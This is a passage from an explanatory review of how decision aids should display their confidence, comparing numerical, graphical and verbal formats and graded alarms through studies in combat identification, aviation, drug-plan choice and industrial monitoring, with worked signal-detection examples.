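# Graphical, numerical and verbal formats for showing a decision aid's confidence

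## What is a confidence display, and what can its format change?

A decision aid is a system that recommends an answer to a person who makes the final decision. Many aids also estimate how likely the recommendation is to be right, and a confidence display is the part of the screen, gunsight or headset that presents this estimate. Much of the research on such displays comes from combat identification, which means deciding whether a detected person, vehicle or aircraft is friendly or hostile.

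Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, built a typical case in virtual reality. A lone figure in camouflage walks towards the participant down a city street, starting 50 or 75 metres away. A simulated headset draws a box around the figure and can add a threat estimate above it. The participant must decide whether the figure is a friend or an enemy. Suppose in such a scene the headset shows "enemy" with "90%" next to it.

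"Enemy" is the recommendation. The 90% is the aid's confidence, which is its estimate of the chance that the recommendation is right for this figure. The aid's reliability is a separate measure, the share of cases in which it is right over the long run. An aid might show 90% on half of its "enemy" calls and 60% on the other half, and if both numbers are accurate, it will be right on 75% of those calls. A soldier who knows only the 75% has to treat every call alike. Reliability can also vary with the setting. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) mention an unmanned vehicle that does poorly on certain terrain. They recommend telling operators both how confidence changes and how reliability depends on context.

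Confidence is calibrated when it matches outcomes, so that answers marked 80% are right about 80% of the time. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to groups of cases, requiring the confidence in an answer to equal the average probability of that answer within the case's group. An aid's "80%" answers might be right 80% of the time overall, but 95% of the time by day and 65% at night. The display would then be calibrated overall but overstate the aid's accuracy to a soldier on night patrol. A calibrated aid can also be useless. If half of all figures are enemies, an aid that shows 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a soldier tell which figures are enemies.

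### The formats

The same 80% can take several forms.

| Format | Example: "enemy" at 80% confidence | What the user does to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Enemy, 80%" | Reads a numeral |
| Frequency | "Enemy, 8 in 10" | Reads a count of imagined cases |
| Bar or dots | A bar four-fifths full, or eight of ten dots filled | Judges a length, or counts |
| Pie | A disc with four-fifths in the enemy colour | Judges an angle or an area |
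| Random mesh | A patch of small squares, randomly mixed, four-fifths of them in the enemy colour | Judges a proportion of colour |
| Degraded icon | An enemy symbol slightly blurred, broken, blended or transparent | Judges the distance from a clean symbol |
| Likelihood word | "Probably enemy" | Supplies a meaning for the word |

Small design choices within a format can change what it conveys. Gardony and colleagues used both a bar and a row of ten dots. The bar filled in exact proportion, but the dots rounded to the nearest tenth, so 75% lit eight dots and 33% lit three. The dots therefore looked the same at 76% and 84%. The scale also ran from 0 for a certain friend to 100 for a certain enemy, so a single number gave both the recommendation and the confidence. A reading of 30 meant "friend" with 70% confidence, but a user could mistake it for weak confidence in "enemy".

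Frequencies and dots are attractive because people can count them. Odds express the same quantity but stretch the top of the scale. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but written as odds it goes from 19:1 to 99:1, about a fivefold increase. Words carry no fixed value, and Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) note in *When Should I Trust This?* that people differ widely over what "very confident" means.

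Blurring or fading the box around a target puts the uncertainty where the soldier is already looking, but Gardony and colleagues warn that it may also make the box harder to see. This is an integrated display, which shows the recommendation and the confidence in one symbol. A separated display, such as a box with a confidence graphic beside it, avoids the problem but adds clutter. Fading also has no natural meaning. Chen and colleagues describe a proposed interface in which an icon's opacity shows how well a vehicle suits a mission, rather than doubt about what the vehicle is.

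### Why the confidence matters: a worked case

Suppose a figure is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy before the soldier sees it. The soldier then glimpses its camouflage, and what he sees is three times as likely with a friend as with an enemy. From that glimpse alone, the odds are 3 to 1 that the figure is a friend. The aid, using its own evidence, recommends "enemy".

To combine the two, the user can convert the aid's confidence into odds by dividing the chance that it is right by the chance that it is wrong, then multiply those odds by 1/3, the weight of the glimpse, which counts against "enemy".

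- At 90% confidence the aid's odds are 0.9/0.1 = 9. The combined odds are 9 × 1/3 = 3, or 3 to 1 for enemy, a 75% chance.
- At 60% confidence the aid's odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The combined odds are 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5, or 2 to 1 against enemy, a 33% chance.

The best answer changes from enemy to friend, even though the recommendation and the glimpse stay the same. The change comes at a confidence of 75%, where the aid's odds of 3 to 1 exactly cancel the glimpse. That is also the long-run reliability of the aid described earlier, which shows 90% on half its "enemy" calls and 60% on the rest. A soldier who knew only that aid's reliability would judge enemy and friend equally likely in both cases.

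Soldiers are not expected to do this arithmetic in the field. In this case the format only has to show whether the confidence is above or below 75%. But the tipping point depends on the glimpse. It is 50% when the soldier has seen nothing useful and 90% when the glimpse favours friend by 9 to 1, so a designer cannot know in advance which distinction the user will need.

The calculation rests on strong assumptions. The general rule, which Nalisnick and colleagues take from earlier work by Kerrigan and colleagues, is to multiply the model's confidence in each answer by the probability that the person would have judged as they did if that answer were true, then rescale the results to add up to one. The rule requires that, for any given true identity, the person's judgement and the model's output are independent. If one misleading jacket causes errors in both the soldier's judgement and the model's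 output from the camera image, multiplying counts a single clue twice. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the assumption fails as a model approaches the best possible predictor. This makes sense because the output of a near-perfect model with access to everything the soldier can see already reflects the information in the soldier's glimpse.

The confidence must also be calibrated. If the aid is right only 70% of the time when it shows 90%, the real combined odds are about 0.8 to 1, and a soldier who trusts the displayed figure picks the less likely answer.

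A display that offers only "friend" and "enemy" has no place for a third answer, which on the street might be a civilian. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, repeats a well-known example of the problem with combining opinions. One doctor gives migraine a 99% chance of causing a patient's headaches and stroke 1%; another gives allergies 99% and stroke 1%. The usual rules of combination make stroke certain, because it is the only diagnosis both doctors considered possible. Farrell's method allows for an answer that nobody listed.

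The most likely answer does not always lead to the best action. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of deciding whether to salt a car park before a cold night. Leaving it unsalted in a freeze loses 100 points and salting it needlessly loses 10, so salting is the better choice once the chance of a freeze passes roughly 10%. In combat, acting wrongly may be worse than failing to act. If shooting a friend is five times as bad as sparing an enemy, the soldier should fire only when the chance that the target is an enemy is above five in six, about 83%, so the 75% in the worked case is too low. Farrell notes that, in practice, rules of engagement determine how much confidence is required to engage.

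### Hits, false alarms and a leaning towards "enemy"

A count of correct answers doesn't show which way a person errs, which matters because of these consequences. Signal detection theory, the standard account of decisions on noisy evidence, scores enemies and friends separately. A hit is an enemy called "enemy", and a false alarm is a friend called "enemy". *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) compares two people on a memory test, and their scores apply directly to two soldiers who each judge 100 enemies and 100 friends.

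| | Soldier A | Soldier B |
|---|---|---|
| Enemies called "enemy" (hits) | 84 | 98 |
| Enemies called "friend" (misses) | 16 | 2 |
| Friends called "enemy" (false alarms) | 16 | 50 |
| Friends called "friend" (correct rejections) | 84 | 50 |
| Share correct | 84% | 74% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 2 | about 2 |
| Response bias (c) | 0 | about −1 |

Soldier A looks better, yet both tell friend from enemy equally well. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person, or a person with an aid, tells two kinds of case apart, regardless of any leaning towards one answer. The formula is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. For A this gives roughly 1 − (−1), for B roughly 2 − 0. What separates the two soldiers is response bias, a leaning towards one answer regardless of how well the person tells the cases apart. Its measure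 is c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]/2, and a negative value means a leaning towards "enemy". Soldier B calls "enemy" on thin evidence, and so catches nearly every enemy and misjudges half the friends. (The calculation assumes that the evidence from friends and from enemies follows two bell curves of equal width.)

When an aid has just pointed to an enemy, a soldier is right to lean somewhat towards answering "enemy". For errors of equal cost, the online supplement *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the ideal cutoff as (1 − p)/p, where p is the chance of a signal (here, an enemy) before the soldier weighs their own evidence. The soldier should answer "enemy" whenever the likelihood ratio of that evidence, enemy to friend, exceeds the cutoff. The cutoff is 1/9 at 90% confidence and 2/3 at 60%. The glimpse in the worked case has a ratio of 1/3, so the soldier should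 answer "enemy" at 90% confidence and "friend" at 60%, as before.

Operators who adjust how readily they call "enemy" according to the aid's confidence in each case will tell friends from enemies better overall, provided the confidence carries information they lack. A confidence display that makes soldiers more willing to call "enemy" in every case changes their bias but not their sensitivity, so they miss fewer enemies but raise more false alarms.

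### Four outcomes, and the gaps between them

Researchers who compare formats measure different things, and a format can do well on one and badly on another.

Reading accuracy is how closely the value a user reads from the display matches the value shown. Reading speed is how quickly the user reads it. An accurate reading can still be too slow. For example, a user may count dots correctly but take longer than the time available in a task involving a walking figure.

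Reliance is how much the user follows the aid. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the probability that the final decision matches the aid's recommendation when the person's own judgement differed from it. This definition excludes cases where the two agreed, because nobody can tell whether the person followed the aid or their own judgement. Final accuracy is the quality of the final decisions, measured as the share correct or as the d′ of the person and aid together.

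People can read a display correctly and still make a bad decision. Wu and colleagues separate two sources of loss. People may fail to tell different displayed values apart, or they may fail to turn what they have learned into the best choice. Making the display more legible will not fix the second failure. For example, a soldier may report "60%" correctly and then call "enemy" because 60% is more than half, forgetting the glimpse.

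Reliance is hard to judge because the literature uses "appropriate" in two senses. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Chen and colleagues sort cases in much the same way, by whether the aid was accurate and whether the operator accepted its suggestion. This is easy to score afterwards, but it counts a sensible decision as a mistake whenever it turns out wrong. Guo and colleagues object that it confuses the outcome with what the person could have known. A sounder definition of appropriate reliance is following the aid when it is more likely to be right than the person is, and not otherwise.

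A person can follow an aid exactly as often as they should and still do no better than if they had ignored it. The aid described earlier shows 90% on half its "enemy" calls and 60% on the rest. Among 100 such calls on which the soldier's glimpse pointed to friend with the same 3-to-1 strength, about 40 will carry 90% and about 60 will carry 60%, because the less certain calls more often involve a real friend. The aid is right on 30 of the 40 and on 20 of the 60. A soldier who follows it on only the 40 high-confidence calls gets 70 answers right, made up of those 30 and the 40 friends among the rest. A soldier who follows it on 40 calls picked at random can expect to get 50 right, the same as by always following the aid or always ignoring it.

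The two soldiers rely on the aid equally often. Guo and colleagues call the second soldier's shortfall discrimination loss, which comes from following the aid in the wrong cases. They distinguish it from reliance loss, which comes from following the aid too often or too seldom. A format that raises or lowers reliance uniformly across cases can reduce only reliance loss.

Decisions can fail to improve even when a user follows the high-confidence recommendations and rejects the low-confidence ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) attributes one such result to the person and the aid having trouble with the same cases. For example, fog that lowers the aid's confidence to 60% also hides the camouflage from the soldier, who then rejects the recommendation but has nothing better to replace it with.

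## Does graded confidence improve decisions, and how many levels are needed?

A confidence display can improve decisions only by leading the user to treat some cases differently from others. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time in half of its cases and 65% of the time in the other half, so it is right 80% of the time overall. The operator, working alone, is right 75% of the time in both halves. An operator who knows only the 80% figure does best to follow the aid every time, and gets 80% of cases right. If the display shows which half each case falls in, the operator can follow the aid in the 95% cases and decide alone in the others. The operator then gets 85% of cases right, the average of 95% and 75%.

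Showing the aid's confidence adds five points here in any format. With a different operator, showing the same aid's confidence can add more or nothing at all.

| Operator alone | Best result knowing only the 80% | Best result with confidence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% (always follow) | 80% | 0 |
| 70% | 80% (always follow) | 82.5% | 2.5 points |
| 75% | 80% (always follow) | 85% | 5 points |
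| 80% | 80% (either way) | 87.5% | 7.5 points |
| 90% | 90% (always ignore) | 92.5% | 2.5 points |
| 96% | 96% (always ignore) | 96% | 0 |

An operator who is right 60% of the time should follow this aid even when it shows 65% confidence, while one who is right 96% of the time should ignore it even when it shows 95%. Graded confidence helps most when the operator is exactly as accurate as the aid, because the operator would otherwise have no reason to prefer either judgement.

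The gain can also disappear if the operator, like the soldier in fog, does worse in the same cases as the aid. Someone who is right 85% of the time in the aid's 95% cases and 65% of the time in its 65% cases still averages 75%. But that person can reach at most 80% by choosing between the aid and their own judgement. Always following the aid would also give 80%, so knowing its confidence doesn't improve their accuracy.

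An extra confidence level helps only if it separates cases that call for different decisions. Suppose the 65% cases are an even mixture of cases at 80% and cases at 50%. A display that separates them lets the 75% operator follow the aid in the 80% cases too, which raises overall accuracy from 85% to 86.25%. Splitting the 95% cases into 98% and 92% would not improve accuracy, because the operator should follow the aid in both. For an operator whose own accuracy never changes, two levels are enough, provided the boundary between them is in the right place.

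All these figures are ceilings. They assume calibrated confidence and an operator who uses it perfectly.

### Pilots in ice and shoppers choosing a drug plan

The most cited evidence that showing an aid's confidence helps skilled people comes from a study in a flight simulator that moved with the controls. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability of 70%. The other half saw a continually updated trend line of the aid's confidence, covering the current encounter and the four before it.

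Pilots with the trend line had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Citing the full paper, Price (2012), in the Clemson University dissertation *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, reports that pilots who knew only the overall reliability made about twice as many errors on the main task. They also followed wrong advice more often, especially when they were busy.

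The reversals are perhaps the most informative result. A pilot whose aircraft is not recovering has to decide whether to persist or doubt the diagnosis. Low confidence on that approach is a specific reason to try something else, whereas an overall reliability of 70% is the same on every approach. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the current confidence value and how much from its history, because the pilots with the trend line had both.

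It doesn't settle whether the trend line took attention away from other work, either. The pilots also had to watch for an equipment failure, which happened once per session, and every pilot in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the extra display was no burden. Price reasonably objects that a task everybody fails can't reveal a difference between groups.

Price's own results were much less encouraging. In a preliminary study, students identified confidence levels of 25%, 50% and 75% from eleven displays while playing a block-matching game. They took about 1.6 seconds to read a pie chart with a numeral beside it and about 2.0 seconds to read the same pie without the numeral. The main experiment used the pie with the numeral.

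In that study, 100 young adults chose prescription drug plans. Each question set three requirements, and participants had 45 seconds to find the answer in a table of 15 plans. An aid suggested one plan. Participants could agree, disagree and pick from four alternatives, or look at the alternatives before deciding. Four groups saw the aid's confidence as a number, a pie with a numeral, a labelled category with a numeral, or a cartoon face ranging from sad to happy. A fifth group was not shown the aid's confidence. In one block of 30 questions, the confidence was calibrated, so the aid was right on 25% of the questions assigned 25% confidence, 50% of those assigned 50%, and 75% of those assigned 75%.

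The format made no detectable difference to trust, accuracy or speed. Having a display at all also seems to have made very little difference. In the calibrated block, the groups with a display got 59%, 74% and 81% of questions right at the three confidence levels, an average of about 71%, compared with 69% for the group without one.

Price also scored how readily people accepted the suggestion, from 1 for immediate disagreement to 4 for immediate agreement. As the aid's confidence rose, the averages were 2.10, 2.62 and 3.15 with a display, and 2.18, 2.49 and 2.94 without one. Even people who couldn't see the confidence accepted the aid's suggestions more readily when it was more likely to be right.

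They could do this because the table was in front of them. Checking one suggested plan against three requirements is much easier than searching 15 plans, and once a person has checked the plan, a 75% beside it adds no useful information. The pilots had no such table to check the diagnosis against. This is the most plausible reason the outcomes differed, and it fits the worked example. Operators use confidence to decide when to stop following the aid, and Price's participants could decide that better by checking the plan themselves.

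Other differences may have contributed. Participants who rejected a bad suggestion still had to find the right plan in what remained of the 45 seconds, and they did not always succeed, whereas the pilots were experts with another course of action to try. With 20 people in each of Price's groups, a real benefit of a few points could also have gone undetected.

A second block tested what happens when confidence is wrong. The display still showed 25%, 50% or 75%, but the aid was right 67% of the time at every level. Participants accepted fewer suggestions at 25% than at 50%, and Price concluded that the misleadingly low figure had made participants distrust the aid. But the group with no display showed a similar drop. Its acceptance score was 2.78 on the questions assigned to the 25% level and 3.54 on those assigned to the 50% level, compared with 2.65 and 3.38 in the groups with a display.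 Some feature of the questions, such as their difficulty, therefore probably caused most of the drop.

### When the user cannot check

In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009), 41 students looked for an enemy target in a simulated radar image that vanished after one second. An aid then showed the chance that a target was present, as a numeral on a coloured bar, which the students could no longer check against the image. A target was present on 75% of the trials where the aid showed 75%, and the 50% and 25% readings were equally accurate. On other trials there was no aid.

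The students followed the numbers closely. With clear images, they reported a target on 77% of the trials marked 75%, on 52% of those marked 50% and on 34% of those marked 25%. False alarms also rose with the aid's confidence, from 26% of target-free trials at the lowest level to 63% at the highest. Spain and Bliss treat this as a drawback of showing confidence, but much of the rise is reasonable, because a higher chance of a target justifies answering "target" more readily. Most target-free trials carried low confidence, so the false-alarm rate over all of them works out at about 37%, almost the same as the 36% without the aid.

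The students used the number too little. Answering "target" whenever the aid showed 75% and "no target" whenever it showed 25% would have been right on three-quarters of those trials. The reported counts imply that the students were right on about 70% of them when the images were clear. When the images were poor, they were right on only about 64% when the aid showed 75% and 53% when it showed 25%, although they had more to gain from following the aid when they could see less.

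Psychologists call this pattern, in which people follow a 75% signal about 75% of the time, probability matching. A person with no other evidence who answers "target" on a random 75% of those trials will be right on 62.5% of them (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), while one who always answers "target" will be right on 75%. Matching therefore lowers accuracy, even though compliance that rises and falls with confidence can look like good trust calibration.

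### Finer steps for buying stocks

The studies discussed so far used two or three levels, or a trend line. In *Displaying uncertainty*, Bisantz, Marsiglio and Munch (2005) varied both the format and the number and size of the steps on the probability scale, which they called specificity. In three experiments, participants bought simulated stocks based on uncertain information about whether each would be profitable. The display gave the probability as a blurred and coloured icon, a phrase, a number or some combination of these.

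Format made little difference to performance, but showing confidence in finer steps improved it. An investor who sees only "above 50%" has to treat a stock at 55% and one at 90% alike, however the display is formatted.

Finer steps help only if people can tell them apart, so a fourth experiment examined what participants took the displays to mean. It used membership functions from fuzzy set theory, which deals with categories that have no sharp edges. A membership function scores, from 0 to 1, how well an icon or phrase describes each probability from 0 to 100%. An icon meant to convey about 70% might score 1 at 70%, 0.5 at 55% and 85%, and 0 below 40%. The taller and narrower the function, the more precise the display's meaning. If the functions for two neighbouring icons overlap almost completely, the icons in practice provide only one level.

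Participants produced very similar functions to one another and across three formats, and the shapes closely matched the meanings the designers intended. People could therefore read the non-numerical displays and use them much as they used numbers, which helps explain why format mattered so little in the stock task. However, that task involved far less pressure than working in a cockpit or on a street patrol.

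### Graded alarms

An alarm is a decision aid that can make only a few recommendations. An ordinary alarm is binary, so it either sounds or stays silent. A likelihood alarm adds stages in between, such as a yellow warning for a possible fault and a red alarm for a probable one, so its colour serves as a coarse display of confidence.

Designers usually set a binary alarm's threshold low so that it misses very few faults. When real faults are rare, most alarms are then false, and operators learn this and begin to ignore them, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. The argument for adding stages is that a graded alarm can keep the low threshold while marking the few alerts that are very likely to be true.

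In an early test, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) had participants perform a tracking task while judging whether a display of four numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. Alerts showed them how likely a signal was. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that such alerts can help people divide their attention between tasks and need not add to their load. The benefit for the number task appeared when the tracking was difficult.

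Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared alarm systems with two, three and four stages, counting the green "ok" light as one stage. Each of their 44 students used one of these systems in a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while the system inspected 100 containers, 30% of which were faulty. All three systems were equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones, and each produced 68 alerts. For each alert, the student chose whether to repair the container, with no other evidence to go on. A needless repair and a missed fault lost the same number of points. The students practised with feedback and then learned how often each colour was right.

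The last two columns below, calculated from the published counts, show the expected number of wrong decisions about the 68 alerts and the lowest expected number that any policy could achieve.

| Alarm | Alerts, with share true | Alerts acted on | Expected errors | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 68 red (43%) | 38 | about 35 | about 29 |
| Three stages | 16 red (88%), 52 yellow (29%) | 16 red, 12 yellow | about 22 | about 17 |
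| Four stages | 16 red (88%), 18 amber (50%), 34 yellow (18%) | 16 red, 12 amber, 1 yellow | about 18 | about 17 |

Wiczorek and colleagues found the same order in people's errors, with significantly fewer at three stages than at two, and fewer again at four. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. Missed faults, the more dangerous error, did not fall significantly.

The last column shows that the fourth stage would not help a perfect decision maker. At equal costs, the best policy with three stages is to repair on red and ignore yellow. Splitting the yellow alerts into amber (50% true) and yellow (18% true) doesn't improve on this, because at 50% repairing and ignoring are equally good. Yet the students' actual decisions improved. With three stages they acted on 23% of the yellow warnings, close to the 29% that were true, which looks like the probability matching of the radar students.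 With four stages they ignored all but one of the 34 yellow warnings. The fourth stage seems to have helped by replacing a vague warning with one that the students were willing to dismiss.

If so, a designer might get the same result with fewer stages. Sixty students later worked in the same simulated plant, some with a binary alarm that sounded only for the cases previously marked amber or red and stayed silent for the yellow ones. About 69% of its alarms were true. Every student who used it obeyed it completely, and this group had higher sensitivity (d′) than the groups with the three-stage, four-stage or usual binary alarms. The group also missed the fewest faults, even though its alarm stayed silent for more of them, because the students ignored none of the alarms it gave. The four-stage alarm also led to higher sensitivity than the usual binary alarm, but the three-stage alarm did not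 do so reliably.

This result is strong evidence against adding stages for their own sake, but it has limits. The high-threshold alarm worked because its single boundary happened to suit the penalties in the task. If missing a fault were ten times as bad as a needless repair, acting on all 68 alerts of the usual system would bring a penalty of about 39 units, all from needless repairs. The high-threshold alarm would bring a penalty of about 72, because the operator would have no way to act on the six or so faults behind the suppressed yellow alerts. A binary alarm's boundary is fixed in advance, but a four-stage display would let the operator move it when the stakes change.

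Using more than four stages seems to improve decisions little in tasks of this kind. Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *The more the better?*, compared three, four and five stages with 48 participants. Four and five stages both produced more correct decisions than three, with no significant difference between them. Shurtleff (1991) found a similar result when people identified polygons as friends or foes. Alarms with four and eight stages improved on a binary one, but alarms with four, six and eight stages did not differ.

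Some experiments have found no benefit. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots keep a cursor inside a target while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. The alerts either gave only a "conflict" warning or added an intermediate "traffic" warning. Across two experiments, they found no advantage for the graded version. In the first, with twelve pilots, graded alerts sped up responses when the tracking was easy and slowed them when it was hard, whereas Sorkin and colleagues had found their benefit when tracking was hard.

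Slower responses are not necessarily worse, because an intermediate warning lets a busy pilot finish correcting the aircraft's path before looking up, and a crossing becomes easier to judge as the other aircraft approaches. But the graded alerts were slightly poorer at separating conflicts from safe passes (d′ of 1.15 against 1.33), which put them at a slight disadvantage in the comparison. The pilots could also look at the traffic themselves, as Price's participants could look at the table.

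One result goes against the idea that confidence substitutes for checking and so helps more when checking is harder. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015) let people verify alarms and made verification harder, but graded alarms still brought no benefit over binary ones. The option to check may change how people treat alarms even when checking is hard, so the explanation for Price's results remains a good guess rather than an established rule.

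Adding "may be present" to every alert is different from grading confidence, because it weakens all the alerts equally and does not help the reader decide which to take seriously. In *The message matters* (2024), people searched mammograms for rare cancers with a computer aid whose message either stated that a cancer was present or was more tentative. They missed fewer cancers with the definite message when it appeared only on suspicious images.

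### Continuous marks in visual search

In the chemical plant, the alarm was the only evidence anyone had. A radiologist or a soldier also sees something directly, and what they see shifts the level of aid confidence at which the best decision changes, as the soldier's glimpse did. One fixed boundary between levels will often be in the wrong place, so finer grading should help even an ideal user.

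Experiments on visual search support this, though the effect is small. Fifteen volunteers looked at six patches of coloured dots, one of which might be a target with slightly redder dots. They picked the most suspicious patch and rated on a six-point scale how likely it was to be a target. A simulated aid used evidence independent of the colours the volunteers saw. In the binary version, it drew a ring around any patch for which its evidence exceeded a threshold, which caught 90% of targets and wrongly marked 10% of the other patches. In the analogue version, every patch had a ring, whose colour changed continuously from grey to turquoise as the aid's evidence grew stronger.

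The volunteers did better with the analogue rings, as measured by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen display with a target gets a higher rating than one without. A simple simulation that added the two sources of evidence had predicted this advantage. The analogue rings did not measurably slow anyone down.

A second experiment, with twelve people, varied the binary threshold and, in some blocks, included targets in only 10% of displays. The analogue format's advantage was weaker, and was clear over a binary mark with a low threshold but not over one with a higher threshold (p = 0.10). Unlike in the chemical plant, changing the threshold had no detectable effect of its own, perhaps because people who can inspect each patch depend less on the aid's threshold.

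Analogue marks could help by ranking the suspicious patches or by letting people dismiss the unlikely ones. A third experiment tried to separate these effects by adding a display that left patches below the threshold unmarked and graded only the rest. Scores with this display were still higher than with binary marks. They were about one point higher again when every patch was graded, but that difference is too small to be reliable with 15 people. A designer worried about clutter could therefore leave the unlikely locations unmarked, grade the rest, and keep most of the benefit.

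## In combat identification, should confidence be part of the target symbol?

The combat identification experiments most relevant to this question simulate an interrogation aid. A device on the soldier's rifle sends a coded laser signal at a target, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet decodes the signal and replies. A reply means "friend", but no reply means only "unknown". Bryant (2009) explains in *Combat Identification (15au)* that such an aid cannot identify anyone who lacks a working transponder.

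Shephard Media's *Cubic DCID-TALON completes assessment* describes a rifle scope that works this way. The soldier places a figure in the crosshairs and presses a switch. If the figure wears the right optical tags, the word "FRIEND" flashes in the scope; otherwise, a question mark appears. An American system for vehicles, which the Pentagon scrapped in 2001, used millimetre waves instead of a laser and returned a result in less than a second, at ranges of up to 5,500 metres. According to Defense Update's *Battlefield Identification System (BCIS)* (2004), the gunner saw a flashing red dot and heard "Friend", or got the response "Unknown".

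An interrogation aid can only confirm friends, but some other aids can suggest that a target is an enemy. DVIDS's *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties*, a US military news report, mentions systems that compare a target's sound, heat and radio emissions with a library of known signatures.

### What "unknown" leaves out

The probability that an "unknown" figure is an enemy depends on who else is in the area and how many friends fail to reply. The examples below assume that enemies and civilians never reply.

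| People the soldier meets | Friends who reply | "Unknown" results | Share of "unknowns" who are enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 enemies, 100 friends | 75% | 100 enemies, 25 friends | 80% |
| 100 enemies, 100 friends | 50% | 100 enemies, 50 friends | 67% |
| 10 enemies, 90 friends | 90% | 10 enemies, 9 friends | 53% |
| 100 enemies, 100 friends, 100 civilians | 75% | 100 enemies, 25 friends, 100 civilians | 44% |

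A question mark in the scope looks the same in all four situations. The transponders work best in the third, yet an "unknown" there is little better than a coin toss, because friends outnumber enemies nine to one. The same thing happens in the air when one force dominates the sky. Most aircraft it meets are its own, so a failure to reply is weak evidence of an enemy.

To calculate these percentages, the interrogator needs more than the lack of a reply. It also needs estimates of the local mix of people and of how often friendly transponders fail. In a laboratory the experimenter knows both, but on a patrol somebody has to guess them, and the displayed confidence will be wrong if the guesses are.

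### Telling people how reliable the aid is

The simplest remedy is to tell soldiers before they set out how reliable an "unknown" response is. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested this with 24 participants in a simulated shooting task. All participants worked both without an aid and with aids of different reliability. The researchers told half of them how reliable each aid was, meaning how often it was right in the long run, and left the other half to judge this from experience.

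A soldier may shoot at an "unknown" because of the aid or because of their own view of the target, so Wang and colleagues measured reliance by comparing each participant's response bias with the ideal bias for the aid.

Suppose a soldier can tell friends from enemies by eye with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5, and shooting a friend is as bad as sparing an enemy. The table shows the ideal behaviour towards "unknown" figures.

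| Chance that an "unknown" is an enemy | Ideal cutoff (likelihood ratio) | Enemies fired on | Friends fired on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 77% | 23% |
| 67% | 1/2 | 89% | 39% |
| 80% | 1/4 | 95% | 57% |

A soldier who has an 80% aid but still behaves as in the top row is ignoring it. That soldier gets 77% of the "unknowns" right, compared with 80% for shooting every one and 85% for using the ideal cutoff. A soldier who fires more readily than in the bottom row is relying on the aid too much.

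The bottom row also shows how much "appropriate" depends on the penalties. If shooting a friend is as bad as sparing an enemy, the ideal soldier shoots more than half of the friends whose transponders have failed. If it is five times as bad, the ideal soldier with the same 80% aid fires on about 73% of enemies and 18% of friends. Bryant defines the ideal bias only for a given share of enemies and set of payoffs. A display could therefore score well in an experiment with mild penalties even though it encourages people to shoot more readily than they should on a real patrol.

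Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their response bias to it more appropriately than those who did not. Bryant reports that people had difficulty estimating the reliability for themselves.

Wang and colleagues also asked participants how reliable they believed the aid was and how much they trusted it. People who believed the aid was more reliable tended to trust it more, and people who trusted it more tended to rely on it more, but believed reliability did not correlate with reliance. The researchers interpret this to mean that a belief about the aid's reliability affects behaviour only if it changes trust.

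That is plausible, but the lack of a correlation between belief and reliance is weak evidence for it. If belief and trust correlate at 0.5, trust and reliance also correlate at 0.5, and belief acts only through trust, then belief and reliance will correlate at 0.25. With 24 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real connection.

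In another experiment in the same Canadian project, researchers varied how the simulated aid was activated and what form its feedback took, to see whether differences between laboratory aids and real prototypes mattered. Both changes affected how much participants trusted the feedback, but neither generally affected how much they relied on it. In 2026 the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, USAARL, similarly reported that aviators' stated trust was not enough to predict their use of automation. They complied with it more when their workload was high. Designers may therefore learn little about how soldiers will use a confidence display by asking which one they trust.

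### A pie or a mesh, together or apart

A briefing can give soldiers one figure for the aid's reliability over a whole patrol, but the figure can go out of date when the patrol enters a village or joins an allied unit with different equipment. A display can keep it current. *Beyond Identity* (Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, 2011) compared four displays that showed both the aid's identification of the target and how reliable that identification was. The paper calls the displayed value reliability, but it can serve as confidence because such a display can change it in real time.

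Each display showed the value as either a pie or a random mesh, which was either integrated with the target's identity or separated from it. The table describes how to sketch each display for an "unknown" that has an 80% chance of being an enemy, with red standing for "unknown". The colours and grid size are only illustrative.

| | Integrated | Separated |
|---|---|---|
| Pie | One disc, with a red slice covering four-fifths of it. The red gives the identification and the size of the slice gives the reliability. | A solid red patch for the identification. Apart from it, a disc in neutral colours with a slice covering four-fifths. |
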